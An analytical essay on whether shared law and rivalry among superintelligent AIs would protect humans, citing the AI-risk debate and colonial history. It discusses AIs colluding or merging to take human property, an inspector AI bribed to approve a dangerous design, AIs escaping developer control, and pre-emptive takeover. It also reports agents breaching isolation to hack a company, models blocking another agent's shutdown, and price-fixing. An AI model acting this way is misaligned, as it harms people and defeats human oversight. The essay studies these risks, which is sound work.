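The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), argues that they might. He compares humans living among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. His argument needs four premises:

1. Humans will own property when AIs overtake them.
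2. AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
3. They will apply the same law to humans.
4. What humans own will buy them a decent life.

Hanson concludes that people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about sharing a good law with them.

Many people own almost nothing, so a law of property would do little for them unless others shared with them. Owners could also become poor without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a family earns 100 a year from its property and spends 10 a year on food and energy. If AIs bid up those prices by 20 per cent a year and the family's income stays the same, it can no longer afford them after 13 years. A family that owned a power station would do better, because its income would rise too. Hanson, however, expects the world to be so rich that human savings will buy a comfortable life.

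AIs might not need law if they could merge into a single agent, according to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page adds that separate AIs could also coordinate without including humans. This is an objection to premise 3 of Hanson's argument, the hardest of the four premises to defend.

### Barnett on institutions

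Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes bringing AIs into a shared legal framework early. He expects some AIs to have their own goals and to seek independence, perhaps by copying themselves out of their developers' control. If the law let them pursue those goals openly, they would have less reason to deceive people. Salib and Goldstein propose property and contract rights for AIs with a similar aim. They argue that under today's law, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would prefer peace.

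Barnett thinks peace depends more on institutions than on shared values. People with conflicting goals live as neighbors without fighting when courts and police work. Athens and Sparta shared a culture and had sworn to take their disputes to courts, but no court could make either obey.

The Greek example supports Barnett's view that values are not enough, but it also shows how hard it is to enforce law on the strongest parties. Humans could enforce a shared law at first, but once they were too weak, AIs would have to enforce it for them. Barnett's argument would then need the same premise as Hanson's, that AIs would apply their law to humans.

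### The fear of being next

Hanson defended that premise the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He writes that short people could organise and kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because they know that blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. Workers don't get rid of retirees either, though they could.

He gives several reasons. Organising such an attack takes a lot of resources, so the victims need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Victims with many ties to the rest of society would hear about the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Each successful attack would also make the next one easier to organise, so everyone would have more to fear.

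Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asks in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* which of the reasons human societies stay lawful would also apply to AIs. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate. Compassion and conformity help keep human societies lawful, and AIs may lack both. But a plotter would still have to win over parties holding most of the power before anyone reported the plot.

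This is harder when there are more AIs. Suppose each AI that a plotter approaches has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot. Among 101 equally strong AIs, the plotter must recruit 50 others for a majority, and the chance that none of them exposes it is about 0.5 per cent. Among five, it must recruit only two, and the chance is 81 per cent. If superintelligences are as few as today's leading AI companies, secrecy will not be much of an obstacle.

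Even a plot that is certain to succeed may not be worth joining. Suppose ten AIs own 100 each and humans own 20 altogether. If the AIs take all of it and share it equally, each gains 2. An AI is then worse off on average if taking part creates more than about a 2 per cent risk that it will later lose everything itself. If humans own 1,000 instead, each AI gains 100 and would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. On this argument, humans are in most danger early on, when they still own nearly everything, and are safest when they own little.

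Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, considers what would happen if the other 49 states expropriated Alaska, whose wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. Each person in those states would gain roughly $3,000, and everyone would then wonder which state was next. Assadi adds that people who fear expropriation stop working and investing, so even those who keep their property find little to buy.

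### What other AIs would learn from a broken promise

An AI that broke its promises to humans would also show other AIs that it might break its promises to them. The Melians similarly argued that if Athens attacked a neutral state, all the other neutrals would expect to be attacked one day and would become its enemies. The Athenian envoys replied that they weren't much worried about the mainland states, whose freedom would make them slow to take precautions. They were more worried about independent islanders and Athens' own subjects. If the envoys were right, most onlookers didn't expect to be attacked next.

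How much AIs would learn from seeing another AI cheat humans depends on what they already believed. Suppose half of all AIs keep their promises to everyone, 40 per cent keep them only to parties that can retaliate, and 10 per cent break them whenever they would gain by it. An AI that cheats humans can't be in the first group, so the chance that it would cheat another AI whenever it stood to gain rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and it could lose some trade as a result.

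If AIs could judge one another better, for example by inspecting each other's code, they might learn nothing new from how one of them treated humans. They would also learn nothing if every AI cheated humans. Concern for reputation therefore helps humans most when many AIs already deal honestly with humans.

The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* calls refusing to hire someone who has broken a contract a powerful cultural technology. Peter McCluskey's reply, *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022), points out that people today rarely worry about being rejected by foragers. He expects that general-purpose AIs would likewise stop relying on human employers. If so, an AI that broke a contract would lose out only when other AIs refused to hire it.

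McCluskey also suggests that AIs may hold each other to stricter terms than people can meet. An AI might avoid contracts with a human who once missed a deadline by five seconds. Humans could then lose their place in the system without any AI breaking a promise to them.

### The prophet who trusted European law

The main reply to Hanson comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. In a 2022 discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, Kokotajlo repeated a comment he had written three years earlier. In it, he imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet says his people will benefit from whatever laws the European nations use to keep the peace among themselves. He expects the tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power.

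Kokotajlo thinks the prophet would have been disastrously wrong. European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. He expects AIs to do the same to humans, even if the AIs have different designs and owners and are fighting one another.

On this objection, great powers have rules among themselves, but outsiders don't benefit from them. The fear of being next may be weak for the same reason. A European government could take land from a Native American tribe without making its neighbours fear for their own capitals.

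Another participant in the discussion objected that AIs would not arrive as conquerors, because humans would build them and each would begin by serving particular people. Hanson considers this kind of integration very important. He expects humans to be safe if AIs gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the law at every step.

Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island called Atlantis, which has the technology of ancient Greece when European explorers find it in 1500. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can invade. Its religion forbids Atlanteans to learn other languages or understand European ideas, although they may use European tools. This rule represents humans' inability to keep up with AI. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy.

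Although the change was gradual and the Europeans started out as servants on terms the Atlanteans chose, Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would remain in control. He thinks they should fear losing their rights or their lives long before 1800.

Atlantis is only a thought experiment, and its religious law makes the two peoples unusually easy to tell apart. Hanson could reply that his kind of integration would blur that difference. But Kokotajlo designed the law to match a real problem, which is that people who can't follow what AIs are doing will find it hard to stay integrated with them.

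### Whether AIs could draw a line around humans

Grace regards a clear dividing line between humans and AIs as the main danger. If everyone can see who belongs to which side, an AI that attacks humans can expect other AIs to join it, so it doesn't have to plot in secret. Taking human property would also look like a special case, and no AI would need to fear being next if the attacks had an obvious place to stop.

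The United States drew such a line until 1865 by protecting the property of white citizens while allowing some of them to own black people. Slaveholders had little reason to fear that they would be enslaved next, and the arrangement was stable for generations.

The retirees in Hanson's comparison are safer than humans would be among AIs because they aren't a permanently separate group. Workers expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, whereas no AI expects to become human.

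An AI might expect to become obsolete, though, because the lead among today's models changes often. Once overtaken, it would be in much the same position as a human, owning things but having little to offer the new leader. If AIs expected this, they would have a selfish reason to protect owners who could no longer compete, much as the Melians hoped Athens would spare them out of self-interest. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan (2026) and Assadi discuss AI retirement and why AIs might fear being next.

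This reason would not persuade every AI. One that wanted only paperclips would hand over its property to a newer model that could make more of them. The AIs could also write a law that protected all software, however outdated, but excluded humans and other animals.

Digital copies of human minds, and people whose brains were partly machine, would make it awkward to draw a line between humans and AIs. Grace therefore thinks humans might be better off among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and she warns against having separate laws for humans and AIs. Hanson similarly advises against treating digital copies of people as property or banishing them to space, because that would divide them from everyone else. Shared ownership could also blur the line. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies, an AI that seized the human shares would make the other shareholders nervous.

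Weaker AIs that fear being next also need enough combined power to enforce the law. Suppose five AIs have 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 per cent of the power. The strongest two together have 46 per cent, so they can't break the law without help, and the other three can enforce it with their 54 per cent. If the strongest two have 60 per cent, the others can't stop them. The weaker of those two might still hesitate, because it could end up alone with a stronger rival that had just shown it was willing to break the law.

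### Checks and balances that leave humans out

*Gaming the Future* is more hopeful and, according to McCluskey, expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the United States constitution. He replies that the constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs will have better tools for cooperation. He also writes that "chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans." Similarly, AIs might check one another very well and still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

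He also considers cats, which have done surprisingly well at getting people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and the cats can't take part in that decision. Humans might similarly live comfortably under rules AIs had agreed among themselves, but have no say when the rules went against them.

The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, are a human minority with some bargaining power. They can negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and the promise is credible because anyone who starts a lawsuit has to leave the community. But they don't organise in groups of more than a few hundred, which makes it harder for them to resist the society around them. They are thriving in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, so McCluskey considers their position fairly tenuous.

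Foresight's main safeguard is that all dealings should be voluntary. McCluskey doubts that this principle can settle what counts as voluntary. For example, some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, but governments want them to display orange safety triangles. He guesses the answer depends on whether roads are property or a commons, which the Amish don't get to decide alone.

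Humans could face the same difficulty over heat from computers. A large enough population of AIs would warm the Earth enough to restrict biological life. Even if the AIs all respected human property, they might disagree with humans about whether the heat violated anyone's rights. McCluskey wonders whether they would tell people "tough luck", or decide that everyone had to become software for their own safety.

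## Whether rival AIs would strike a deal at humanity's expense

Premise 3 is that the AI powers would stay rivals instead of combining. Superintelligences that cared nothing for humans could gain by combining, and they may be better than states at making reliable agreements. It is less clear why they would partner with each other instead of with humans. Today's AI agents sometimes cooperate without anyone telling them to, but nobody seems to have tested how rival agents treat a weaker third party.

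A deal could hurt humans even if the rivalry mostly continued. The peace of 421 BC didn't end the hostility between Athens and Sparta, but it gave the people of Scione to the Athenians.

### What the rivals would gain

Suppose two equally strong AIs control resources worth 40 each and humans hold another 20. If the AIs fight over everything, the war destroys 30, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 70.

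| What the AIs do | Each AI can expect | Humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Fight over everything | 35 | Nothing |
| Make peace and leave humans alone | 40 | 20 |
| Make peace and divide what humans hold | 50 | Nothing |

As in Goldstein's model, the waste of war explains why the AIs prefer 40 to 35, but humans would welcome a peace on those terms. The AIs need a separate reason to rob humans, which here is the extra 10 each AI would gain. If the AIs lost more than 20 in seizing the humans' 20, because humans fought back or wrecked what was about to be taken, the AIs would do better to stop at peace.

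Rivalry protects humans in this example only if an AI that attacked them without the other's help would leave itself vulnerable to the other. Suppose the attack would tie up so many of its machines that its rival could probably defeat it. Each AI would then leave humans alone out of fear of the other, as people who hope rivalry will protect us expect. An agreement not to take advantage of each other during the attack would remove that fear, so this protection depends heavily on whether the AIs could trust such an agreement.

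### Trusting the agreement

Each AI would do best by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Suppose an AI that turns on its partner during the attack ends up with 70 and leaves the partner with 10. If both keep the agreement, each gets 50, and if both cheat, each gets 35. Each AI does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein see between humans and AIs.

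The AIs might escape it by examining each other's programs first. If either found a plan to cheat, they would call off the deal and fight, which is worth 35 to each. When inspections catch 90 per cent of such plans, cheating is worth 38.5 on average, compared with 50 for honesty. With these numbers, inspections need to catch only about 57 per cent of plans for honesty to be the better choice.

States have no check as good as reading a rival's program, but doing so may be harder than it sounds. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, calls today's neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices" because nobody can read an AI's plans in them. A superintelligence would be much better at reading such plans, but its rival would also be much better at disguising them. The superintelligence would also have to make sure that it had been given the rival's real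 program, and an AI that hands over its real program may be showing a competitor how to defeat it.

The AIs could need less trust in each other if they took what humans have a little at a time. Neither would then gain much by cheating once, and each could stop cooperating as soon as the other did. But going slowly would give humans time to respond.

### Merging instead of trading

*trade or merge?*, a post on the SL4 mailing list, compares AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts, and deal with each knowing things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but making sure managers serve the owners becomes harder. Two AIs could merge by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and property. The original AIs would then have nothing left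 to fight with.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a tonne of steel makes one crate of either. The merged AI would try to maximise

score = w × crates of paperclips + (1 − w) × crates of staples,

where w is the weight on the first AI's goal. This looks like a compromise, but if w is 0.6, each tonne of steel adds 0.6 to the score as paperclips and only 0.4 as staples, so the merged AI never makes a staple. The second AI would refuse to merge on those terms. It would want a guaranteed share of the steel, or a fair lottery to decide which goal the new AI adopts.

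A weighted average works better if each extra crate matters less than the one before. The table's last column assumes that each AI values its product at the square root of the number of crates.

| Weight on paperclips | Steel used for paperclips if all crates count equally | Steel used for paperclips with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any amount | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% |

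Humans don't appear in the score, so the merged AI would be a singleton as indifferent to them as the original two were. But if three AIs merged with equal weights and square-root values, and one of them wanted humans to flourish, the new AI would spend a third of everything on humans. Since a third of what a superintelligence controls could be far more than people need, humans might be better off than when the AIs were rivals. A merger is dangerous for humans mainly when it leaves out every AI that cares about them.

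Wei Dai gives a reason to think a deal between rival AIs might come at humanity's expense. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safe AI needs it too. His example is an AI that lets a human shut down both it and its successor. Other AIs presumably wouldn't want to put all their property into a joint successor that a human could shut down. The AIs that are safest for humans could therefore be unable to join such a deal.

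Dai also concludes that Hanson's plan for AIs to share laws with humans would probably be futile, because AIs that can merge would not need laws among themselves.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, contains a merger of this sort. Misaligned superintelligences in the United States and China jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two sides. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around humans for about three months, then finds the humans too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025) quotes this passage in *My response to AI 2027*.

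### What could go wrong with a merger

AIs that disagree about facts may both expect to lose by merging. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, another SL4 post, describes two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and what it could otherwise buy with the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI would pay for an attempt, because it would expect to get 2.7 rather than 2.

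A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination at most a 50 per cent chance. An attempt would then be worth no more than 1.5, so the merged AI would keep the money. Each of the original AIs would think it had given up 2.7 for 2. They could fix this by requiring the merged AI to try both combinations, but they would have to foresee every important disagreement of this kind before merging.

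An AI may also lack goals that anyone could write down as a score. Present systems lack them, as far as anyone knows. Two such AIs could still negotiate over a successor's design, but they would find it harder to check that the successor served them both.

Power could become concentrated among fewer rivals even if no AIs merged or struck a bargain. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) points out that copies of an AI that all obey one person could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. The work of coordinating human employees grows faster than their number, which limits how big a company can get. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Copies with the same goal would need much less coordination.

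### Why humans might have no part in the bargain

*AGI Ruin* discusses rivalry between superintelligences in two of its numbered points. In point 34, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, he thinks the obvious outcome is that they would cooperate with each other and not with humans.

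Point 35 is about schemes that set one AI to check another. In the example, an AI whose secret goal is to make staples designs a tiny machine for humans, and an AI whose secret goal is to make paperclips inspects the design. The designer doesn't know the inspector's goal, but it could commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that let a dangerous design through, and a clever enough inspector could verify the commitment. The two AIs would then in effect act as a single opponent, even if humans thought they were checking each other.

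Both points depend on AIs being able to verify commitments in a way that humans can't. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, finds this plausible but thinks the argument doesn't need it. He argues that the strong can combine against the weak simply because they talk to each other more often. The example of the tribesman who tried to play two colonising nations against each other comes from his post.

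The tribesman's offer is reasonable, but it loses value between his meetings with the nations, while they discuss borders, trade and how to divide the territory. One nation hints at the offer to win a point in another argument, and the other becomes more suspicious of a trap. The tribesman loses without anyone planning a conspiracy, because the nations change the terms while he is away.

AIs that exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one would have this advantage to an extreme degree. But frequent talks don't always lead to agreement, and for most of the war they didn't for Athens and Sparta. Ruthenis's argument explains why humans would do badly out of any deal the AIs made, but it is a less convincing reason to expect a deal.

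An AI that cared about people might also represent them in the negotiations. It could verify the other AIs' commitments on their behalf, as an interpreter might have done for the tribesman. In Yudkowsky's example, neither AI cares about people.

### Whether incompatible goals rule out a deal

Some critics reply that misaligned AIs would be mortal enemies. If one AI's goal is to turn all matter into paperclips and another's is to turn it all into pencils, they can't both succeed, so sooner or later they must fight to the death. The same could be true of two versions of a single product if the developer changed the goal between them, even just from blue paperclips to red ones.

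Rival AIs can gain from compromise even if each wants the whole universe. An AI that values every galaxy equally would rather have half the universe for certain than a 40 per cent chance of all of it. Two AIs would have nothing to bargain about only if their goals were exactly opposite, as when one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible. If one wanted paperclips and the other wanted pencils, both would do better by getting rid of humans and then tossing a coin for the universe than by letting humans switch them both off.

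The critics' argument about trust is harder to answer. Two AIs that expect to fight each other eventually have a strong reason to strike first, and rapid shifts in power strengthen it, as in Goldstein's model. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity is 2 per cent now and doubles every year. It must then beat every other AI, and the number of AIs triples every year. If all the AIs have an equal chance in that last fight, its chance of winning overall falls from 2 per cent now to 1.3 per cent in a year and 0.9 per cent in two. It should therefore attack at once, even though it will almost certainly lose. If the number of AIs grew by only half each year, its chance would rise to 2.7 and then 3.6 per cent, and it would do better to wait.

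Humans might therefore see many failed attacks by weak or outdated AIs before a successful one. These attacks would be dangerous but would also serve as warnings. Alternatively, an AI that was falling behind might accept poor terms from the leading AIs while it still had something to offer them, which would bring a deal closer.

Misaligned AIs may also want different things done with humans. One might want people gone, while another wants them kept alive and permanently happy on drugs. The second AI would have to stop the first, and could do so by exposing its plans. That would make humans trust the second AI more and remove a competitor.

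### Mutual deterrence

The investor Albert Wenger draws a more hopeful comparison with nuclear weapons in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog, Continuations. He argues that the Soviet Union and the United States avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other, and that this became possible only because spies gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the bomb. A superintelligence might similarly expect others to attack it if it tried to dominate the world.

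Wenger thinks this could lead AIs to hide. In Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, civilisations keep quiet so that more advanced ones won't find and destroy them. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would avoid collecting too many resources, because other AIs would notice. It might keep only enough to carry on with what it was doing, even if it didn't care about humans.

If each AI took little for fear of the others, more would be left for everyone else, including humans. AIs that hid from each other would also find it hard to negotiate a deal against humans. But deterrence works against an AI that acts alone. If all the AIs agreed to take what humans had, nobody would be left to punish them, as long as none took so much that it frightened the others. Continuations concedes that a group of AIs might gang up on humanity, and claims only that a world of many superintelligences could also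 settle into a fairly stable balance.

The balance would also have to last as the AIs grow. An AI that stays small to avoid attention may fall behind one that risks growing, and the others would have to notice in time to stop it together. Humans might then be useful to them as an ally who could tip a close contest.

### The debate over the second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a leading AI could kill humanity as easily as *AI 2027* describes. He objects that the scenario gives its leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

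He estimates that cleaner air, faster detection and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Such defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. In the example of two AIs and 20 units of human property, they would make the 20 units harder to take. But they require some AI to build them and some local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control.

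*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of the essay on LessWrong, started a long argument about whom the AIs would side with. Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher, pointed out that AIs would build the defences, and that in the scenario all the best AIs are in the same coalition. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other during the fastest progress. But at least one would also need an aligned AI, and he thought aligning it would probably put that company more than three months behind.

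Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Another commenter, GideonF, was less sure. An AI that joined two others might get a third of everything, but it might ask humans for 80 per cent in return for helping to defeat the other two. Even if the deal among the AIs were certain to succeed, the deal with humans would be the better choice if its chance of success were above about 42 per cent.

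Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't hold a superintelligence to such a deal, that it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, and that any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would have hidden faults. This is a good reason for humans not to trust the AI, but the AI could still make the offer. If humans accepted, premise 3 would be true, because the AIs would have fought each other instead of combining, but humans would still end up under a singleton that had broken its promise.

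Tom Davidson, another participant, asked, "Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?" A single misaligned AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. He thought the AIs would be no better at communicating with each other than with humans, because humans can make their offers openly, while AIs have to plot against them in secret.

Finnveden replied to Davidson that he favoured making such offers but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought humans were unlikely to make AIs a credible promise of a large share of all future resources. Beyond some level of AI ability, humans would also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. An informer is useful only if people can distinguish it from an AI that falsely accuses its rivals to get rid of them.

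Davidson thought humans had an advantage in keeping promises, at least at first, because they could rely on legal institutions they wanted to preserve. An AI planning to seize power is planning to lie and break the law, which makes it a less credible partner. He compared such AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after destroying the old legal order. He also thought a modest offer might be enough. An AI that gained little from each extra unit of resources, like the ones with square-root values, wouldn't need to be offered half the universe.

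Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each to have some bargaining power after the takeover. He also saw a less than 50 per cent chance that humans would make a large enough offer, even if one would save them. Davidson accepted that AIs would eventually become good at finding useful deals and that humans might not, but said a few people could make a credible offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden doubted that a few people could give an AI anything lasting, such as legal rights or weapons, unless a government helped them.

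Davidson seems to be right about the period when humans still control courts, money and computers, since they can protect and pay an AI that informs on others. Finnveden's objections get stronger as AIs gain power relative to humans. Humans would have the best chance of breaking up an alliance of AIs before it became strong enough to be worth joining.

### How today's AI agents treat one another

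In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

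All these agents came from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about what rivals from different developers would do. Still, they cooperated even though the test's designers had meant to keep them apart, and they harmed a third party, apparently without hostility toward it. About 500 of the agents didn't take part.

AI agents sometimes protect another AI they have worked with. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another agent's shutdown. Some models interfered to prevent it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so almost every time when the other agent had been cooperative, and about 15 per cent of the time when it had not. The agents were colleagues rather than competitors, and the difference suggests that past cooperation mattered more than the fact that both were AIs.

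Language models may also favour AIs without any agreement. In *AI–AI bias*, published in PNAS, Laurito and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of texts about the same kind of thing, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked them to choose. GPT-4 chose product descriptions it had generated 89 per cent of the time, while human testers chose them only 36 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts and film summaries. GPT-4 was partly judging its own writing, but other models showed a similar preference. This preference for a certain style could put people at a disadvantage if AIs chose whom to hire or buy from, though it is far from an alliance.

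Market experiments come closer to a deal at someone else's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two sellers, both run by GPT-4, set prices over many rounds. The sellers ended up pricing above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Because they used the same model, each may have been able to predict the other's choices easily.

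In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, ran a contest in which agents operated competing vending machines and each tried to make the most money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, including three dollars for a bottle of water. The agents were still rivals, since each kept only its own profits, and Claude continued to exploit the others where it could, selling chocolate bars at a large markup to one that ran short of stock. The agreement came at the expense of the simulated customers, who could not object to it or offer any of the sellers something better.

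In war games, rival models have been much worse at reaching agreements. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could make concessions, up to complete surrender, but never did.

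Payne's result counts against the idea that capable AIs will always find a bargain that avoids war. But the players could not make binding agreements, and they were acting out human crises, which may have led them to imitate the leaders in books about the Cold War. The vending-machine agents had an easier task, because a competitor who broke the agreement could do only limited damage before the others noticed.

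None of these studies included a weaker third party that could act for itself. Hugging Face didn't know about the agents until they attacked, and the vending-machine customers could only buy or not buy. A better test would have two strong agents from different developers and a weak one that owned something both wanted. The weak agent could offer its help to either, and the experimenters could let the strong agents make binding agreements in only some of the games. If the weak agent did much worse when the strong ones could make binding agreements, that would be evidence against premise 3.

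## Weak peoples between rival empires

Weaker peoples sometimes won good terms from rival empires, but usually only while both empires needed something those peoples could withhold. States between rivals were more likely than others to disappear, because each rival feared the other would take them first.

Both sides of the debate about AI appeal to this history. A commenter on Ruthenis's post objects that real colonisers raced and fought each other for territory and cooperated very little, while local peoples picked sides. Ruthenis asks how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter replies that outcomes varied a great deal, without claiming that the colonised generally benefited. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thinks the choice of ally probably mattered.

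The choice of ally explains only some of the difference. In 1637 English colonists, with help from two neighbouring native nations, burned a fortified Pequot village in what is now Connecticut and killed several hundred people. The Susquehannock traded with the Swedes, Dutch and English and allied with Maryland, but in 1675 Maryland's militia joined Virginia's in besieging them. The Cherokee were more numerous and lived further inland, so they might have lasted longer whichever allies they chose. They kept part of their homeland while Britain, France, Spain and later the United States competed in the region. By the 1830s the United States had no rival nearby. It forced the Cherokee west, and perhaps a quarter of them died.

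Colonisers also cooperated more than the commenter acknowledges. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and agreed to stay on their own sides. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, they went on competing but recognised a shared interest in keeping other powers out of the New World. The people who already lived there had no part in the treaty, which fits Kokotajlo's objection that rules among empires need not cover outsiders.

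Treaties with an empire didn't reliably protect weaker states either. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, writes that African and Asian countries with commercial treaties were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted European embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Nagpur, whose leaders often took them as recognition of statehood. But Britain never set up diplomatic missions there, and often invaded later. The embassies themselves may not have protected anyone, since Britain and France probably opened them in countries they already regarded more or less as equals.

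### The Haudenosaunee and the Great Lakes nations

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations, later six, in what is now upstate New York. French Canada lay to the north and the English colonies to the south and east. In the 1690s the Haudenosaunee fought the French as allies of the English, who gave them little help, and French forces burned several of their towns. In 1701 they made peace with France at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in its wars with England. At Albany that summer, they gave the English king a deed to a huge area of western hunting grounds and asked him to protect it.

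For about half a century, neither France nor Britain wanted to drive the Haudenosaunee to the other side, and both sent them gifts. The Haudenosaunee let the French build a post at Niagara and the British build one at Oswego, so traders from both empires competed for their business. Ruthenis doubts that playing both sides does the weak much good, but here it worked for two generations.

Rivalry between empires helped the Haudenosaunee more than it helped their neighbours. The Haudenosaunee protected their own position partly by selling land that other native nations used, and in 1768 they sold Britain the Shawnee's hunting grounds in Kentucky.

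Around the Great Lakes, the French depended on native allies even more. New France had about 55,000 colonists in the 1750s, and the British colonies had more than a million. The historian Richard White, in his 1991 book *The Middle Ground*, argues that neither the French nor the Algonquian-speaking peoples of the region could get what they wanted by force, so they worked out shared customs. When an Algonquian killed a Frenchman, French law required an execution, while local custom let the killer's people make amends with gifts or captives. As a compromise, the killer's people might hand him over and the French might pardon him. The nations called the French governor their father, but expected a father to give presents and settle quarrels, not to give orders.

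The Haudenosaunee then helped end the rivalry that had served them well. In 1759 about 900 of their warriors joined the British army that captured Niagara, and French Canada surrendered the next year. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, no longer had to compete with the French for allies, and he cut the gifts and restricted gunpowder sales. In 1763, the year France formally gave up Canada, the Odawa leader Pontiac and others went to war and took eight British forts. Britain then resumed the gifts and tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachians.

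That recovery happened because Britain found it expensive to fight the people who lived around the Great Lakes and changed its policy. Britain had no serious European competitor in the region by then, so rivalry can't explain the change.

American independence created a new pair of rivals, Britain and the United States. Most of the Haudenosaunee fought for Britain, while most of the Oneida and Tuscarora, two of the six nations, helped the Americans. In the peace of 1783, Britain gave up its claim to the land south of the Great Lakes without mentioning its allies there. Although the Oneida had chosen the winning side, New York State acquired most of their land in 1788.

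British officers in Canada kept supplying the nations of the Ohio country, who destroyed an American army in 1791. Three years later, another American army defeated them at Fallen Timbers. The commander of a nearby British fort shut its gates on the retreating warriors because he didn't want to start a war with the United States.

Those nations got one more chance in the War of 1812, when the Shawnee leader Tecumseh helped Britain capture Detroit. At the peace talks, British negotiators first demanded a permanent Indian territory between the United States and Canada. They dropped this demand when the Americans refused, and settled for a promise, never enforced, to restore the land the nations had held in 1811. White ends his account in 1815. After that, the United States had no rival empire competing for these nations' help, and over the next three decades it moved many of them west of the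 Mississippi.

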